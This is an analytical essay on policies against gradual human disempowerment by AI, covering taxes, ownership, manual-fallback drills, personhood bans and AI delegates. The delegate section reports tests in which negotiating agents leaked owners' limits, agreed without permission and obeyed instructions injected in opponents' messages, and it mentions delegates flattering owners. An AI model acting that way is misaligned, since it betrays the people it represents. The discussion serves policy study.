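Even if a ban on superintelligence worked, it would still let companies replace their staff with narrower AI systems that follow every instruction. Keeping people in power would then depend on changing what institutions are allowed to do, or what they gain by doing it. Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible measures into four groups: measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the influence of people, and "system-wide alignment", which means keeping whole economies, states and cultures working for people who are no longer needed.

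"Gradual Disempowerment" acknowledges that no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process it describes, and says that limits on AI are likely to be mostly stopgaps. Complying with a limit means giving up something valuable, and the more a company has to give up, the more it gains by getting round the limit. A country that adopts a strict limit alone may also fall behind, until the strongest economies are the ones where people have the least power. A safeguard is therefore more likely to last if whoever adopts it gives up little or gets something in return.

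### Measuring lost influence

Economists already publish labour's share of national output, and Kulveit and colleagues want a separate figure for AI's share. They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, the amount of money those systems spend unsupervised, and how much popular culture still comes from people. They suggest using the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law. Boudreaux told RAND that he and Moon are developing "agency audits", which would estimate how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

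Measurement costs so little that companies have few reasons to avoid it and a country can safely start alone. The difficulty is telling whether AI is helping workers or displacing them, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question. Suppose an accountant and an AI system together produce $200,000 of work a year. Any way of dividing the credit between them is arbitrary, but a firm could estimate how much output it would lose if either one left. The accountant still has leverage if output would fall to $80,000 without her, but almost none if it would fall only to $195,000, even if her title and salary haven't changed.

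Measurements protect people only if somebody acts on them. Legislators could decide in advance what will happen when an indicator passes a set threshold, so that they don't have to win the argument again later, when companies are richer and people have less influence.

### Minimum numbers of people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend human participation thresholds (minimum requirements for the presence of people in decisive coalitions) in fields such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They suggest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of coalitions as a measurable part of AI risk.

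On a five-member company board that decides by majority, a rule that every decision needs at least one human vote would stop machines from acting alone, but four machines and one compliant person could still run the company. A rule that people must hold three of the five seats would protect them better, but only while all three voted together.

Neither rule covers the drafting of the options. A threshold might have to apply to that stage too, for example by requiring people to draft at least one proposal without AI. A company could also technically comply with the rule by appointing directors who accept whatever the software recommends. Shareholders would want such directors more as the software's judgement improved, and an inspector would find it hard to prove that a director wasn't exercising independent judgement.

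Requiring a minimum number of people to approve a decision is least of a disadvantage where decisions are slow anyway. A country loses very little by having people choose its judges or decide whether to go to war. An air defence unit that needs three officers to agree before it fires may lose to one that doesn't, so armies would probably give up human approval of fast decisions first.

### Being able to run without AI

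Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. To be able to do so, organisations would have to keep the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and decision-making bodies. Engineers who plan for breakdowns have a method for testing this. They decide how long a service can be down and the minimum it must still provide during that time. Then they list the people and records this minimum requires, and cut off the system to see whether the plan works.

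| | Minimum service | People | Records and equipment | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Emergencies, births, urgent operations | Doctors who can read scans and nurses who can work out doses unaided | Printed lists of patients, allergies and medicines; paper forms | Run a ward without AI for a whole night shift |
| Electricity grid | Power for hospitals, water and heating | Engineers who can balance supply and demand; crews who can work switches by hand | Paper maps of the network; radios with their own power | Control one district by hand at a quiet time |
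| Benefits ministry | Payments to existing claimants | Caseworkers who know the rules; officials with authority to pay | An offline copy of last month's payments | Decide a random sample of claims by hand and compare |

Real failures show how much the preparation matters. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored supply within about six hours. In May 2021, criminals encrypted computers belonging to Ireland's health service, and the service shut down its whole network. Staff went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments. The criminals handed over a decryption key within a week, but recovery took about four months, and officials expected the cost to reach about €100 million. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of officials'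 files that had no backup, so skilled staff could not have replaced them.

Reliability rules for the North American grid already require control centres to test their backup arrangements every year and run on them for at least two continuous hours. This is a useful precedent, but a backup control room may use the same software as the main one, so a test of whether automation can be reversed would have to turn off the AI in both.

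An organisation that still employs people can have them practise working without AI and lose only a small share of its output. Suppose a hospital's doctors get through half as much work without AI. If each doctor works one shift in ten unaided, the hospital loses 5% of its output. The loss would stay below 10% even if AI made the doctors a hundred times faster, because they would still use it for nine shifts in ten. Practice would cost far more if AI could do the work without the doctors, because the hospital would then be paying them as a reserve, as towns pay firefighters to wait for fires.

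A successful drill shows that a hospital could manage without AI for a night, perhaps a week. To take the work back for good, the country would also have to keep training new doctors every year. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human capability and delegation together, assuming that people need practice to learn and forget what they don't use. They find a critical threshold for lasting dependence. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes a related model in which very accurate AI leaves people worse off because they stop making the effort that maintains their shared knowledge. The thresholds depend on the models' assumptions, so neither model gives a ministry a safe level of delegation, but both are reasons to hold drills well before they seem necessary.

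Countries that adopt safeguards risk falling behind those that don't, but manual fallback has less of this problem than most. It also protects against hackers, fires and faulty updates, so a country has a selfish reason to pay for it before others do. A firm with thin profits might still skip it and hope to avoid an outage.

### Barring machines from owning property

Machines could not build up wealth if the law stopped them from owning anything. AI systems can't own property under American law, and some states have passed laws to stop judges from changing that. Idaho passed the first in 2022, and North Dakota and Utah followed. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts that the Idaho bill's sponsor warned fellow legislators about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, software and "any type of machine" from its legal definition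 of "person", according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

These laws deny AI legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties. Nobody loses anything they currently have, which helps to explain why the laws pass easily. But *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) points out that they don't settle whether AI agents may run a company. A company is already a legal person, so machines that ran one would control its land and money without owning anything. Some newer bills, such as those in Missouri and Ohio, would also bar AI from specific activities, and AI Frontiers gives holding corporate office as an example. Even then, human directors could sign whatever the software drafts, and an American company that disliked one state's rule could usually incorporate in another.

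*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues for the opposite policy of letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Salib and Goldstein think that under today's law, people and AI systems with aims of their own could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other, although both would do better in peace. If AI systems had these rights, both sides could profit from many small trades and would have something to lose by fighting. This is a serious argument about machines that might rebel, but it is much weaker when the machines are obedient, and giving obedient machines property would create new competitors for land and energy.

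The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the state laws and bills for having no expiry date and no mechanism for scientific review. It suggests a ban could lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it. That is sensible if the main worry is mistreating a conscious machine. But a ban meant to keep people in power might then come up for renewal just when companies run by AI had the most money to spend on lobbying.

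### Taxing AI

Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, both to give people money and to subsidise human participation in important sectors. Three Democrats introduced a bill for such a tax in the US House of Representatives in August 2026. Major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that models process, or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less, and would increase as it rose further. Rep. Greg Casar's office says the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

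At current revenues, the tax would raise very little. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Together, that is $108 billion a year. If the 3% rate applied to all of it, including foreign sales, they would pay $3.2 billion, or about $12 for each of America's 267 million adults. That would cover wages of $60,000 for 54,000 people. Taxing Google and others would raise more, but even the entire revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is only about $400 per adult.

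The tax could raise more as revenue grows. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. If it tripled every year for three more years, the same tax would raise about $330 per adult. That is still far too little to live on, so the rate would have to rise a great deal if AI replaced most wages.

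The proposed trigger is flawed because official unemployment counts only people who are looking for work. If ten workers in every hundred are unemployed, the rate is 10%. If six of them give up looking, only four of the remaining 94 count as unemployed, and the rate drops to 4.3%. The AI tax would then fall back to its lowest level although nobody had found a job. The share of adults in work would be a better trigger.

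A tax this low would not save many jobs directly either. Suppose Hammer Co. pays an accountant $60,000, plus $4,590 in payroll tax, and could buy software that does the same work for $6,000. A 3% tax adds $180 to the price of the software. To make the accountant cheaper, the tax would have to be nearly ten times the software's price, and the company could then save almost $60,000 a year by evading it. Osmonbekov quotes Bill Gates's complaint that the present tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". According to PYMNTS, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told the Wall Street Journal that correcting this imbalance could work better than a new tax on computing. In the Hammer Co. example, though, abolishing the payroll tax would close less than a tenth of the gap between the cost of the accountant and the cost of the software.

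*Position* describes how a government could collect a tax on tokens. The cloud company that runs the AI model would check how many tokens the developer had billed for and report the tax due. If it couldn't verify the number, it would apply a rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system. Tax would be due in the country where customers use the AI, so a developer couldn't avoid the tax by moving its headquarters, and countries with no AI companies would also get some revenue.

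A firm that runs a freely available model on its own computers doesn't buy tokens, but the House bill would tax it if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. This would be hard to prove against an employer that stopped replacing people who left, and much of the change so far has happened that way.

*Position* would exempt AI services that one business sells to another from tax, and *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) also distinguishes final services from productive investment. The exemption helps a country stay competitive because its exporters don't pay more for software than foreign rivals do. But it would also cover the accounting software at Hammer Co. Taxing businesses' own use of AI would discourage them from replacing people but put them at a disadvantage, so governments have to choose whether keeping people in work or staying competitive matters more.

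In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems accumulate resources for themselves. They treat taxing those systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the right tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. Their analysis assumes that people could still collect the tax.

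### Owning a share

The public could own part of the AI companies instead of taxing them every year. Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would put a 50% stake in the largest AI companies into a public fund. Fortune (2026) reports that Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion and the companies to pay a 5% dividend, enough to send every American about $1,000 a year.

Half of OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth much less than the $7 trillion Sanders estimates. In November, the two companies were worth $1.27 trillion and $1.8 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). A 5% dividend on half of their combined value would be $77 billion, or about $290 per adult. For a half share to be worth $7 trillion, the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total, so Sanders's estimate must include many more than these two.

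| Source of money | Total per year | Per American adult |
|---|---|---|
| 3% tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $3.2 billion | $12 |
| All of their revenue | $108 billion | $400 |
| 5% dividend on half of both companies | $77 billion | $290 |
| 5% dividend on a $7 trillion fund | $350 billion | $1,310 |

The dividend is also doubtful. Companies pay the same dividend on every share, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay out $153 billion to all their owners, which is more than their revenue. Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). The fund could sell shares to pay people sooner, but it would then receive less of the future profits, which are the reason for having it.

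Ownership could still be worth more than a small tax if AI companies came to earn much of the world's income, and it would also bring votes at shareholders' meetings. Under Sanders's bill, seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would represent the public. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* criticises the reach of their power. The public would have more wealth in its name, but if the commissioners decided by majority, four people would control its half of the industry.

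A public fund also depends on the government continuing to pay. Alaska has shared income from its oil fund with residents since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court allowed it. Tom Davidson suggests individual accounts, which would be harder for a government to take money from unnoticed. Founders who expected to lose half of their next company would also have a strong reason to start it in another country.

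By December 2026, neither the tax nor the fund had become law. The midterm elections improved their chances somewhat by giving Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, but President Trump could still veto either bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

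### Reserving jobs for people

A law can also ban the use of machines for certain jobs. New Jersey has banned drivers from filling their own petrol tanks since 1949, so its stations still employ attendants. The rule has lasted because it costs each driver little and applies to every station in the state, so no station can undercut the others by dismissing its attendants.

Recent laws on AI have protected a few human roles, mainly for the sake of patients. In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000, though therapists may use it for paperwork. A Tennessee law that took effect in July 2026 is much weaker. LexBlog (2026) reports that it forbids companies to advertise an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. A company can still sell a chatbot that listens to people's troubles if it doesn't describe the product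 that way. People can also talk to a general chatbot for free, and if it helps them, they will have little sympathy for the ban on AI therapy.

A job that the law reserves for people provides an income but not necessarily any leverage. If New Jersey's gas station attendants went on strike, legislators could let drivers pump their own gas the next day. A strike has force only if the workers can't be replaced, and the law can't guarantee that once machines can do the work.

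The case for reserving jobs for people is stronger when the job may require refusing an order. Judges, election officials, soldiers and police officers can stop a government from ignoring a vote, even if machines would do their routine work more cheaply. Reserving some of these jobs would preserve a check on rulers and cost much less than reserving half of all jobs. But a ruler who wanted to remove that check would have a strong reason to repeal the law, so it would need constitutional protection and would have to take effect before the machines were introduced.

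### Making people's influence stronger

Most of these measures restrict machines, but Kulveit and colleagues also want to help people keep up, through faster and more representative democratic processes, rules requiring AI systems to produce laws and scientific work that people can understand, and AI delegates. They suggest conditional prediction markets, in which traders bet on what would happen if, for example, a parliament passed a law. These markets could show voters the likely consequences of a handover before it becomes hard to reverse.

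These tools have an advantage over limits because a government gains from forecasting well and deciding quickly. But they can't determine what people should want. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, since it would make the state more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. AI systems that know more than human traders could also end up setting the prices in a prediction market.

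System-wide alignment is still only a research programme. Kulveit and colleagues think it will need ideas from fields such as ecology and institutional economics. They say nobody yet has a convincing account of how people could keep real influence over a society that uses highly capable AI throughout. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a set of taxes, thresholds and drills would be enough to preserve that influence.

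### Whether a few leaders could agree

The danger of falling behind depends on who else is competing. Davidson's point that the leaders in AI are few enough to make a deal applies here too. Other countries would find it hard to overtake them without advanced chips. If the leaders all adopted the same expensive safeguard, none of them would fall behind the other leaders.

Suppose two countries each get 4 points a year if both limit AI and 2 if neither does. If only one limits AI, it gets nothing and the other gets 6. Compared with keeping the limit, a country that cheats gets 2 more points a year until its partner notices and drops the limit too, then 2 fewer every year after that. If each country values a point next year at 90% of a point now, a cheater comes out ahead only if it goes unnoticed for at least seven years. Large data centres would be very hard to hide for that long.

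The calculation holds only if the honest country can still respond. If two years of secret progress gave the cheater a permanent lead, the threat to drop the limit would no longer deter it. Companies face the same temptation to cheat, and competition law may prevent them from agreeing among themselves to slow down.

International tax policy is a mixed precedent for taxing AI revenue. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate, even though countries had long competed to offer low rates. But in January 2026, after pressure from the US government, they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main provisions. A tax on AI revenue would also fall mostly on American companies, so it could face similar pressure.

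Leaders who can coordinate may protect only themselves. A president and a few chief executives could agree to keep AI systems from taking control of their governments and companies, but still let those systems replace nearly everyone else. Citizens would have to demand thresholds, drills and a share of ownership while those leaders still needed their work and votes.

Foreign inspectors could check some of these promises more easily than others. Tax rates and property laws are public, and inspectors could attend a hospital's drill. They would find it much harder to tell whether a minister made a decision or only signed it.

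## Joining people with machines

A rule that reserves a job for people costs more to keep as machines get better at the job. Such a rule would be unnecessary if a person working with a machine did better than the machine alone, because employers would then hire people for the better results. People might also try to keep up by having AI systems act for them, or by connecting their brains to computers.

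### What happened to chess teams

Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, played with a computer's help the following year. He recalled in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books that he and Veselin Topalov each had a PC running chess software during their games. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but with them he only drew 3–3, because the software spotted tactical blunders for both players and cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

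In 2005 a chess website held a tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers playing alone. Two American amateurs with three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters because they directed their machines better. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a good method for working with a computer could beat a strong player with a worse method.

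People often used such teams, nicknamed centaurs, to argue that humans would always have something to add. But the engines kept improving. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), tournament evidence suggests that a player's own strength at chess came to matter less, and skill at choosing and tuning engines more.

In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines, even that contribution has nearly gone. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the 32nd world championship with a score of plus two, helped by an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth with plus twelve. Edwards used to win by finding moves that earlier engines missed, but thinks neural-network engines have left little room for this. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126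 draws and ten wins in the next final, which lasted nearly three years and ended in August 2025. All ten wins came because one player had died, and ten people shared the title.

The draws don't prove that people add nothing to an engine, because perfect chess is probably a draw and there may be nothing left to add. Business and science have no such ceiling. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) gives a better reason to doubt that people are needed. It describes a simulated team of a superhuman engine and a program that imitates human play, which had a lot of potential to do better together. A human style of play can therefore still help a much stronger machine, but a program can supply that style. Another program, with no chess expertise, learned to recognise which of the two had the advantage in a given position, and did so better than an expert. If software can also learn to manage the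 team, it can take over the role that engines had left to people.

### Teams at work

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly on AI that predates today's chatbots. Teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the result depended on which was stronger. When people were better than the AI, teams did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, teams did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

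In one experiment, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 69%. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) uses the hotel review figures to illustrate the problem. The people who were worse than the AI at spotting fakes were also poor at deciding when to trust it.

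The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier review. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The shortfall may have grown, but the old figure of 0.23 is within the new estimate's margin of error. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

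Forecasting gives a similar result. In a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that combining the best human forecaster's predictions with those of the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not improve on the model alone. No other pairing of a person with a model helped either. The people and models made their predictions separately, and they might have done better if they had discussed them.

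The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is for a person to improve its results by overruling it. Suppose a system gets 95 cases in 100 right and a person overrules it in ten. At most five of those changes can be corrections, so at best she breaks even. If the system gets 99 right, her ten changes correct at most one mistake and spoil at least nine right answers. She can still help, but only if she overrules the system very rarely and is nearly always right when she does.

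In the 2026 analysis, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead to follow up, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The result makes sense, since a person who does the part she is better at doesn't have to judge when to overrule the machine. But this arrangement lasts only while people are better at some part of the task. In his interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud expects that including people in fast, automated production will eventually seem "scary" or "irresponsible", because they are unreliable.

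Duvenaud mentions Workshop Labs, a project that tries to extend the period in which people and machines complement each other. It would let people create and own digital clones of their expertise. An accountant could then earn money from her clone's work, at least until employers could get the same expertise from a general AI system.

### Sending a machine to speak for you

An AI delegate represents a person's interests, so she doesn't have to be as fast or clever as the machines she deals with. Kulveit and colleagues want delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with the competition that is replacing humans. Tom Davidson writes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that many problems of overseeing an automated state look real, but that people might fix them if everyone had an AI system actively representing their political interests.

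A delegate first has to learn what its owner wants, and one way is from her past choices. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used data from Brazilian volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies taken from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than assuming that each volunteer would back every proposal from the candidate on her side of politics. The models were old by 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

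Another method is to ask people for their views. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name, where an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. At intervals she chooses, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those on which it judges that it knows enough. It writes an opinion for her, may propose a joint statement, and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed. The site then uses all the rankings to pick a winning statement. Each week it emails her about the action most likely to have misrepresented her, which she can edit or withdraw. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes similar checks for AI systems that vote people's shares, with a notice of each vote and the reasons for it.

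Users rarely made these checks. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only eight had revised one. When a user corrected her agent's notes, the correction affected debates the agent joined later but not similar ones it had already joined.

The agents also tended to write similar opinions. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within a debate, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone scored 0.745, and those written after interviewing the user on the topic scored 0.649, though there were only 33 of these. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The similarity may have come from the language model's own tendencies, and if millions of delegates ran on the same few models, those tendencies could sway a vote without any citizen having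 chosen them.

A delegate could also bargain. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled with one another without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the real goods. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Participants generally thought the deals were fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

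Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each around an eighth of the $20 average price. People didn't notice the difference and rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one market and the weaker model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results. Instructing an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. These were volunteers trading with colleagues in a friendly market, and companies would probably exploit a weak agent more thoroughly.

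This supports the objection that citizens' delegates would lose to the delegates of firms and states, especially if governments keep the most capable systems for themselves, as Duvenaud expects. If people chose delegates that flattered them, the delegates would presumably describe a poor deal as a good one.

Delegates can also act against their owners' interests by accident. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 freely downloadable models in scripted negotiations, such as refund claims and disputes over deposits. A simulated owner set limits and could approve or refuse requests. In 48% of the agreements they reached, the models broke at least one duty to the owner, for instance by revealing the worst terms the owner would accept or by agreeing without permission. When a model revealed those terms, the other side offered exactly those and nothing better. The models followed instructions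 hidden in the opponent's messages between 5% and 57% of the time, depending on the model. Liu ran the models with little or no step-by-step reasoning, so leading commercial systems may breach their duties less often. A regulator could use the same kind of test to check delegates before people relied on them, since it finds breaches in the record of what the delegate did, whether or not the owner was satisfied.

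*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) considers AI representatives that would act in people's long-term interests even when this went against their stated wishes. Such a representative might spare its owner some bad decisions. But it would be much harder to check, because a vote she disagreed with could mean it was wiser than her or that it had stopped representing her.

Even a loyal and brilliant delegate needs something to bargain with, just as the best lawyer can't negotiate a good salary for someone whose work nobody wants. Delegates could help people use their votes and property, which may be worth a great deal to Davidson's owners, but they can't replace the leverage that comes from being needed.

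### A faster connection to the brain

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016, has argued that people will need to merge with AI to avoid becoming irrelevant or like its house cats. In his view, the main obstacle is low bandwidth. Computers can exchange a trillion bits a second, while a person typing on a phone sends perhaps ten. An implant could remove this limit and make AI feel like another layer of the mind.

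So far, implants have mainly restored lost abilities. Casey Harrell, a climate campaigner, has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Electrodes in his brain pick up signals when he tries to speak, and software turns them into words. The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices* reports that he has used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about six when he typed by moving his head. In a copying test it got 99.2% of words right. *Brain-computer interfaces decode attempted speech into words for people with paralysis* (2026) adds that he has communicated more than 1.9 million words in nearly two years, and that another system has reached 78 words a minute.

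A different implant lets people type by trying to move their fingers. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*, one of its two users, who has a spinal cord injury, typed 110 characters a minute with 1.6% of words wrong. The other typed 47 characters a minute.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated that human thought and action run at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character carries only about one bit of new information because English is so predictable. The same conversion allows a rough comparison with the implants.

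| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by head movement | 6 | 0.5 |
| Implant, attempted finger movements | 22 | 2 |
| Implant, attempted speech (Harrell) | 56 | 5 |
| Implant, attempted speech (fastest cited here) | 78 | 6.5 |
| Fast typist | 120 | 10 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 | 13 |

Brain implants are transforming the lives of people who can't speak, and may soon let them communicate as fast as ordinary speech. If Zheng and Meister are right, implants can't go much faster than that, because the limit is how fast people think. They suggest that Musk might as well use a telephone instead of an implant. Their estimate of the speed of thought leaves out a lot of unconscious processing, such as the constant adjustments that keep a cyclist upright, so the brain handles far more information than it suggests. But employers who pay for someone's judgement are paying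 mostly for slow, deliberate thought.

Correspondence chess shows that speed isn't the main problem in joining people with machines. A faster link to their engines would not have helped the players, because they could no longer improve on the engines' moves. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so choosing one conveys only about five bits, which even a slow typist can send in seconds, and the players had days.

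Faster links between people and machines don't remove the incentive to leave people out of decisions. Suppose a decision takes 50 seconds of human thinking, nine seconds of typing and one second of machine time. A perfect implant would save only the nine seconds of typing, while removing the person would save 59 seconds.

Enhancement would therefore have to improve the thinking itself. Biological methods are slow. If parents chose an embryo in 2027 for its likely intelligence, the child would not start work until the late 2040s. An implant might instead do some of the thinking, but a firm could then run the same software without the person, so the implant would give her employer no more reason to need her. She would also depend on whoever maintained and updated that part of her mind. She might still be glad of the implant, and whether such merged beings would be welcome successors is a separate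 question.

### Whether the person still changes the outcome

Removing the person from a human-AI team and seeing whether the results get worse tests whether the person contributes. Researchers seldom do this. Only 171 of the 1,955 results that Vaccaro and colleagues collected include the AI working alone, so most of the studies can show that AI helps people but not that people help AI. The same test works for an implant. A delegate can be tested by changing what its owner wants and seeing whether the delegate votes or bargains differently.

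A person who improves an AI system's results can still lose her job if her time costs more than the improvement is worth. Suppose a reviewer raises a system's accuracy from 95% to 96% over 1,000 decisions, and each extra correct decision is worth $100. She adds $1,000, but if her time costs $3,000, a firm that dismisses her will do better than one that keeps her. Competition also discourages owners from supervising their AI delegates, since a delegate that stops to consult its owner may lose a deal to one that doesn't. Correspondence chess has kept its human players because the championship is for people, however little they add. Even so, Tani doubted whether 17 qualified players would want to enter the final planned for late 2026, and proposed postponing it.
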